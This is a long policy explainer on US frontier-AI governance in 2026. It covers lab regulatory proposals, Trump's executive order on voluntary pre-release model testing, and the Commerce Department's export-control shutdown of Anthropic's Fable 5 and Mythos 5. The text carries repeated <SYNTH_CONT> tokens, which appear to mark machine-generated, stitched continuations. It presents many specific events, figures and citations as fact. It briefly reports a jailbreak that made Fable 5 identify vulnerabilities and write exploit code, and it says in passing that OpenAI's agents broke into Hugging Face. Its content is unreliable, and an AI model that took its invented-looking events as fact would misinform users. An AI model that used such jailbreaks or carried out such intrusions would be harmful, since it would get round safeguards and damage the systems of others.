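Amodei had gone well beyond the June framework, which does not include a pause between models. Altman and Brockman had moved even further from OpenAI's earlier position. Requiring a laboratory to prove its safeguards before it continues means that someone must be able to reject the proof, and OpenAI had refused in June to give CAISI that power. Hassabis's statement committed Google DeepMind to the least, because few people object to the principle of human control and the pact's terms are still unsettled.

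Anthropic had also done some of what Sacks dared it to do. Amodei disclosed that the company had pushed back its frontier model releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The delay is short, but a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to delay itself. Amodei still argued that only a law could ensure "universal compliance." *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic."

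### Would the rules protect the companies that propose them?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious regulatory capture. He wrote that big laboratories can absorb its fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family," but that it would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. A fixed cost does weigh more on a small company, but whether that amounts to capture depends on which companies would have to pay it.

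Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a start-up with a $1 billion research budget would spend 2 percent of that budget on it, while a rival with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue. The start-up has a fair complaint, but it is hardly a small business, and the framework would not cover a typical company that customizes a model for its own staff. Sacks's example therefore doesn't hold under these thresholds, and Terry describes the November proposals as rules for frontier companies too.

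His charge is stronger against OpenAI's blueprint, which doesn't say where its threshold lies or who pays for the tests. Khan compares its audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, but would define the frontier by performance. That makes sense for safety, since a cheap model can be as dangerous as an expensive one. But a small team with an unusually good model would then face the same tests as Google, and a 30-day wait could do more harm to a company with one product and little cash than to one with many products.

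A safety rule could also disadvantage open models without mentioning them. Anthropic wants evaluators to take a model's safeguards into account when judging its risk. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors users and blocks dangerous requests, while an open model with the same abilities might fail because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. The rule would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models.

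Of the provisions, Amodei's proposed pause fits the charge least. The companies with the best models get the most help from those models in developing the next ones, so a pause would probably hurt the leaders more than the companies trying to catch up.

The laboratories could gain more from writing the tests than they lose by complying with them. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with developers to create methods for measuring AI's self-improvement, and rely partly on measurements the developers supply. Khan observes that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. The same problem would arise in an industry-funded regulator. Thomas points out that its existing members would have an interest in choosing who else must join. He proposes that a government supervisor set the membership threshold and that independent members hold a majority on the board. FINRA's board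 has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

Critics think the companies also influence regulation through what their proposals leave out. Khan calls OpenAI's focus on catastrophes defensible but convenient, because it leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which account for most AI regulation and its costs. Google discusses privacy and children's safety but separates them from the frontier regulator's work. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that in doing so, the company is helping to define "what counts as an AI problem."

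Safety advocates object to exempting small companies for a different reason. As VandeHei and Allen note, they have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download them and remove their guardrails. Lawmakers can't fully satisfy both groups, because each exemption that protects a small developer from unfair costs also leaves its models untested.

### Do the companies support bills that contain what they ask for?

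OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires the yearly audit that the company wants in federal law. Its support for the Great American AI Act draft fits its proposals less well. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's frontier requirements, which don't include a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, the main duty OpenAI wanted to add to the state laws. Lehane still welcomed the draft. OpenAI would apparently accept a bill without its central proposal, although this one would also give it the override of state law it wanted.

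Brockman's position is harder to explain. He co-wrote November's call for limits on AI, yet he was one of the largest personal donors to Leading the Future. That super PAC was spending heavily against Alex Bores when OpenAI's blueprint named Bores's RAISE Act as part of the foundation for federal legislation. The super PAC favors a national standard, so opposing Bores and supporting the blueprint can be consistent. But thezvi wanted the blueprint to be the position of the PACs that OpenAI supports, as well as the company's own, before giving it full credit.

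Anthropic's lobbying since 2025 matches its proposals better. Amodei says it supported all three state frontier laws, and in June he promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's testing proposal. But none of those laws allows a government to delay a model's release, so they burden Anthropic less than its own plan would.

Anthropic would also let federal law override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest in its framework, and even then only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. The draft Great American AI Act would probably fail this test, given Bullock's doubts about whether CAISI could enforce an auditor's findings. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action applied a similar standard to the draft, telling Roll Call that a national law should "protect at least as much as it preempts." The FRONTIER Act comes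 closer to what Anthropic wants because it allows emergency orders against dangerous models.

Google says it has supported state laws that require safety frameworks and incident reports. It also notes that most frontier laboratories already have such frameworks, so these laws require little new from the company. Google and Meta both fund a super PAC focused on California's legislature. Meta's position has been more consistent, since it opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and still prioritizes wide access.

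H.R. 6356, a House bill, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want such a requirement, and they could lobby for this bill. A public endorsement would show their position more clearly than a lobbying report.

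## How did the US government come to call model testing security and not regulation?

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump cancelled an order that made AI developers report their safety tests to the government. Less than 17 months later, he signed an order under which the NSA can study the most capable models before release. His administration calls the first order regulation and the second a security partnership. The second is voluntary, at least on paper, but the security label does little to distinguish them because President Biden had also based his reporting rule on a national security law. The label was more useful inside the White House, where some of Trump's aides wanted testing and others objected to anything resembling regulation.

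### The 2023 reporting rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. He based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. The rule required companies building especially large models to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity protections and safety test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).

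The commerce secretary had to define which models the rule covered. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, according to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a model trained on genes and proteins can be dangerous even when it is quite small.

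Under this rule, officials received reports but not the models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* carries a correction stating that developers had to submit the results of their own tests and that the government would not run independent ones.

The technology trade group NetChoice complained that the order would keep new companies out of the market and expand federal power over innovation. That complaint fits the reporting rule poorly, since no model had reached the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations by the middle of 2024. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, noted that the order was driven by concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses but took the authority for its testing and reporting rules from a Cold War defense law. This is a fair point about the order as a whole, but the reporting rule was the part most closely tied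 to defense. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), thought most AI systems would escape the rule because it was aimed at models that posed a "serious risk" to security.

Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an audience in Paris that countries would win the future by building AI, not by "hand-wringing about safety," according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

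### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal and became CAISI in June 2025. After complaining about regulation under the guise of national security, Lutnick promised in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence, he said CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards."

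Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, called this language "somewhat contradictory." Lutnick may have meant that the old standards were a pretext and the new ones would be real, but he didn't name any standard he was dropping. FedScoop reported that the center's main role looked about the same.

The reason for the work changed most. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and to test models under voluntary agreements. He also asked the small office to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service describes the wider change as a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

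### Mythos and the "FDA for AI"

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, made voluntary testing look inadequate to some officials who had dismissed AI safety a year earlier. Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its hacking abilities and shared it with the government and a small group of American technology and financial companies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials didn't apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI gave more partners access to it. Kahn calls the treatment of Mythos a "kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and it began before Trump had signed anything.

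By early May, White House officials were drafting an executive order and had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. People at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps." Some officials wanted the government to have early access to models but no power to block their release. *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that others wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. The national cyber director's office had been working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local agencies used them.

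According to NIST, the agreements CAISI announced on May 5 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across the government take part. Within days CAISI removed the announcement from its website. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cites a person familiar with the matter who said staff were told to remove it without being given a reason. By then Commerce and the intelligence agencies were competing to run the tests, but it is unclear whether that led to the removal.

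The day after the announcement, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox that the White House was studying a process that would allow models to be released only "after they have been proven safe." He added, "Just like an FDA drug." A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so Hassett was describing a licensing regime.

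His colleagues quickly backed away. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers." She didn't mention drugs or rule out testing, but Mitchell took the post as a sign that FDA-style approval was unlikely. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, told Fox Business that the real problem was Chinese models, which would soon have the same abilities. He said the answer was to harden American systems. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs."

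Republican voters did not drive the retreat. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters, 79 percent wanted government testing and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers.

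### The order Trump wouldn't sign

The draft that reached Trump two weeks later was much weaker than Hassett's version. Developers could choose to give the government up to 90 days of access. A clause ruled out reading the relevant section as authority for compulsory licensing. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, the draft also deferred the question of what to do if testing showed that a model was a risk.

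The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a May 21 signing ceremony but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had spoken with Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of Axios' sources said the order was "just something doomers wanted," using a dismissive name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

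Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose the voluntary tests. But according to the Politico report that Kahn cites, he then told Trump that the tests could become a de facto licensing regime and that a later administration might make them compulsory. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the three men also won over officials in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett runs.

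Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that other sources attributed the postponement to several chief executives being unable to attend. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. He later signed a version in private.

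The draft couldn't formally block anything. But Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that a company that accepted a 90-day review would release its models later than a rival that refused. They cite a three-month period in which companies released six models. They still thought the draft worthwhile, because officials would otherwise keep getting access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

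Part of the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the draft. xAI had agreed to CAISI testing two weeks earlier, so Musk presumably didn't object to testing itself. Nearly everything known about the calls comes from anonymous officials, many of them on the losing side, and the companies haven't published what they asked for.

### From 90 days to 30

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order over the following week, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the White House that it couldn't put off a policy forever while their models kept improving. After a meeting on June 1, which Sacks joined by phone, Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and he signed the order the next day.

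The two texts are nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists only two notable differences. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14. The commerce secretary was also added to the chain of officials to consult, which in the draft went straight to the director of NIST.

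The licensing clause in the signed order uses the same words as the May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, although Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) gives the impression that the clause was new. This makes it harder to understand why Sacks changed his mind. On June 2 he praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). If the clause does forbid it, so did the draft he helped to stop.

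The shorter period is a concession, but a smaller one than it looks. Both texts set a maximum for a voluntary arrangement, so a developer could have offered a week or nothing under either. The number matters if companies expect trouble for refusing, because officials will then ask for the maximum. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war," since Trump signed practically the same document and the fear of a compulsory system remained.

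### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers testing. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to build a system. Commerce and NIST only had to be available for consultation. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

Clause (a) calls for the classified benchmarking process, which tests how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and for the threshold that makes a model "covered." Secrecy makes sense because published tests of hacking ability would help attackers judge and improve their own systems. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate."

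The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI's agreements and the state frontier laws, by contrast, deal with biological risks.

The same clause leaves the determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA but doesn't need their agreement. There is no public comment period and no appeal. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), a commentary on the May draft, describes this as the deepest break with Hassett's comparison. The FDA takes public comments on its rules, publishes evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies keep their work secret by default. But the FDA can keep a drug off the market, and section 3 gives the NSA no such power over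 a model.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, which has three parts. First, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, but is not required to.

Second, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." The 30 days are counted back from that release, although WIRED and others describe them as counted back from public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, 60 days before public release. The text requires protection for the company's secrets and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about so many models in federal systems would attract attackers.

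Third, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. A chosen company benefits greatly. A bank, for example, is safer if it can use a model to find flaws in its own software before criminals get a similar tool. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried that this arrangement would let officials "pick winners and losers," which Wiles had said the administration didn't do. The order provides no criteria for the choice or way to settle disagreements. Like the draft, it also leaves open what happens when the tests go badly.

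Under clause (c), the disclaimer, nothing "in this section" may be read as authority for a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Sacks's "expressly forbids" is too strong, because the clause withholds that authority but does not ban the use of other powers. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and later in June the Commerce Department used export controls on two Anthropic models. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer would need some other law to challenge officials who began treating the framework as compulsory.

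| | Is it compulsory? | Which models? | What does the government get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule, 2023–2025 | Yes | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports on training, protections and the company's own tests |
| CAISI agreements, since 2024 | Only for companies that sign | Those the developer submits | The model, often with weakened safeguards |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | No | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | The model, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and a say in choosing them |

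Trump's order therefore asks developers for more than Biden's did but doesn't require them to do anything. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry." It also repeats Wiles's line about winners and losers almost word for word.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Trump's new AI executive order*. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports two opposing criticisms of the word "voluntary." Senator Bernie Sanders objects that a voluntary order does almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls voluntarism a "continuing fiction" that could give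 officials control over much more than security.

### "Obsolete 48 hours after"

Cairncross gave the administration's fullest argument against regulation on August 4, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished it. According to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information so that government and industry could respond to breaches together. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before.

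Forty-eight hours is an exaggeration, but the worry is sound. A federal rule can take years to write, and one that named particular hacking tests would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. But this matters more for how to write a rule than for whether to have one. Clause (a) directs the agencies to "maintain" their benchmark as well as develop it, and they could update the tests just as quickly if companies had to take them. California avoids the problem differently, by requiring each developer to write and follow its own safety plan.

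### The framework nobody outside could read

On the day Cairncross spoke, officials met AI companies at the White House to go over the framework that section 3 had called for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended. Officials did not plan to publish the framework, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

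OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped write rules that most other developers couldn't read. The three had already seen a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, in which a developer compares two versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the August briefing said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

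The administration gave no clear reason for the secrecy. Forlini suggests national security or a wish to avoid outside comments, but can't tell which. Security would explain hiding the tests, but section 3 classifies only the benchmarking process. Officials could publish the definitions, the timetable and the way they choose partners without revealing the tests. Five Democratic senators had asked for roughly this the day before the meeting. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, on how the government would decide which models are risks and how a developer could appeal.

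Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but her source said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Several officials from different agencies would review the model, keep it in a high-security environment, and log access in detail. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during this time. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff, which would seriously restrict a company that uses its unreleased models to write code.

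Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling." Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Thierer, who opposes such rules, expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what Biden had done.

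### Open models and smaller developers

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. Cairncross said at Black Hat that open source had a "vital" role in spreading American AI around the world, so the administration may not have wanted to slow it down. The exclusion is awkward on security grounds, because testing before release is most valuable for models that developers can't recall.

The open models that worry US officials most come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA, so including open models would have made a difference mainly for American ones.

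The exclusion spares American developers of open models from review, but some of them told Nolan they feared it would hurt them. If customers come to think of tested closed models as "government-approved," a bank or a hospital may avoid a model that never had the chance to be tested. Companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Smaller developers of closed models have a similar complaint. As Campus Technology points out, the largest companies already have security teams, contacts in government and secure ways to share an unreleased model. A start-up might not know that its model was close to the threshold. Although the framework is voluntary, a start-up can't easily ignore it, since the government could later favor participants when it awards contracts or research money. There is no public evidence that the government has done so, and no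 published data on whether any start-up has lost a customer because its model wasn't reviewed. These fears are reasonable, but the developers who have them haven't yet seen the rules.

### The Super Intelligence Force and Trump's "guardrails"

In September, after several AI executives called for a slower pace and more government oversight, Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." As evidence, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He was describing control by the president's own judgment, which a company can't plan for as it would for a rule.

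On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and Wiles, and its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members. Trump said the task force would coordinate federal work on AI and consult consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He didn't announce any new power to test or stop a model, but putting an intelligence official in charge fits the previous year's shift of responsibility from a civilian standards office toward the security agencies.

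Trump sounded more flexible in November than in May, when he had feared that even a voluntary review would get in the way. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

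## What happened when the government used security powers to stop a model release?

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Commerce lifted the requirement on June 30, after Anthropic added a safeguard and promised to cooperate on later releases. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies at the government's request.

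The Commerce Department relied on export law and never claimed that Anthropic needed permission to sell a model to Americans. Several lawyers doubt that export law covers people who use a model over the internet.

### The earlier fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the administration were already in court over a different security power. Anthropic's contracts barred customers from using Claude, its family of models, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic refused.

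Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk." The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a product from its information systems, including those its contractors work on. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and courts later ruled differently on the designations made under them. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company.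 On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

The Pentagon can reasonably refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further, because Anthropic would have lost private customers as well. In June, neither court had issued these rulings yet, and many people saw the export order as a continuation of the same dispute.

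### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public. Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking attempts. The company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

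Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before transferring either model to any destination abroad or any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. The law firm Spencer Fane says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

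The order covered a Canadian customer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. American citizens and permanent residents weren't covered, but they lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't describe the evidence for this.

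### What went wrong with the safeguards

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, had found a "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Amazon's report reached the government and that reviewers at the NSA also raised concerns.

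Sacks, the former AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports. By his account, a "highly credible" partner showed that the safeguards could fail, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that the export control was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

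In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases by every frontier developer, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists all of them.

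Later in June, Anthropic added some evidence that others could check by running the task from Amazon's report on less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could also produce the demonstration code. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

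The two accounts are closer than they seem. Fable's safeguards did fail, and the output doesn't seem to have been very dangerous. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it named the models and the government published nothing comparable, so Anthropic's account of this failure is more convincing. The government still had a reason to worry, because the safeguards are all that separates Fable from Mythos, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. An official who saw one flaw in the safeguards might well have wondered whether there were others.

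It is harder to tell whether Anthropic refused to act. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration made a milder claim, that the company "failed to respond seriously." Anthropic's statement doesn't mention a request to pull the model.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global.

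### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the models returned in two stages.

On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available first. That order makes some sense, since the government knew who would be using Mythos 5.

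On June 30, he lifted the requirement for both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. According to DW, which cites Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to three commitments from Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second commitment matters most because it covers models Anthropic hadn't built yet. The terms are also too vague for anyone to know in advance how much cooperation would be enough, and Commerce would judge any breach as well as having the power to cut off the models.

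Under the arrangement, Anthropic said it would give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests. It would share its threat reports before publishing them and set aside a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. It also promised to work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

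The company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but Fable 5 now rejects more harmless requests during ordinary coding as a result. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they believed the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government shut the model down. But this is Anthropic's account, and CAISI may have had reservations that the company left out.

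Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first measure. A scale like this might have shortened the argument in June, although it would have been more credible if someone other than the developers had written it.

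Lutnick announced on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" appeared to conflict with the administration's statement that it didn't approve models.

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the possibility of another shutdown would threaten the sale. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the government could take similar action again, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported in October.

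### The law behind the letter

The legal route from a 2018 export statute to a worldwide shutdown has several steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through a long set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations.
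2. The rules cover information as well as objects. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, it has in law exported them to India.
3. Making a new rule usually takes time and public comment. An "is informed" letter avoids both. The bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions, and the requirement applies at once. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
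4. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary license application may get, and that this one had no interagency review. In June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, including Jay Obernolte, had asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for identifying emerging technologies. If that process applies, citing the interim power doesn't obviously excuse the department from it.

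Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The order applied to nearly eight billion people, while a letter about chips usually concerns particular buyers in one country.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Anthropic's customers use Fable by sending questions to the company's computers and getting answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably isn't an export, at least when the user is in the United States.

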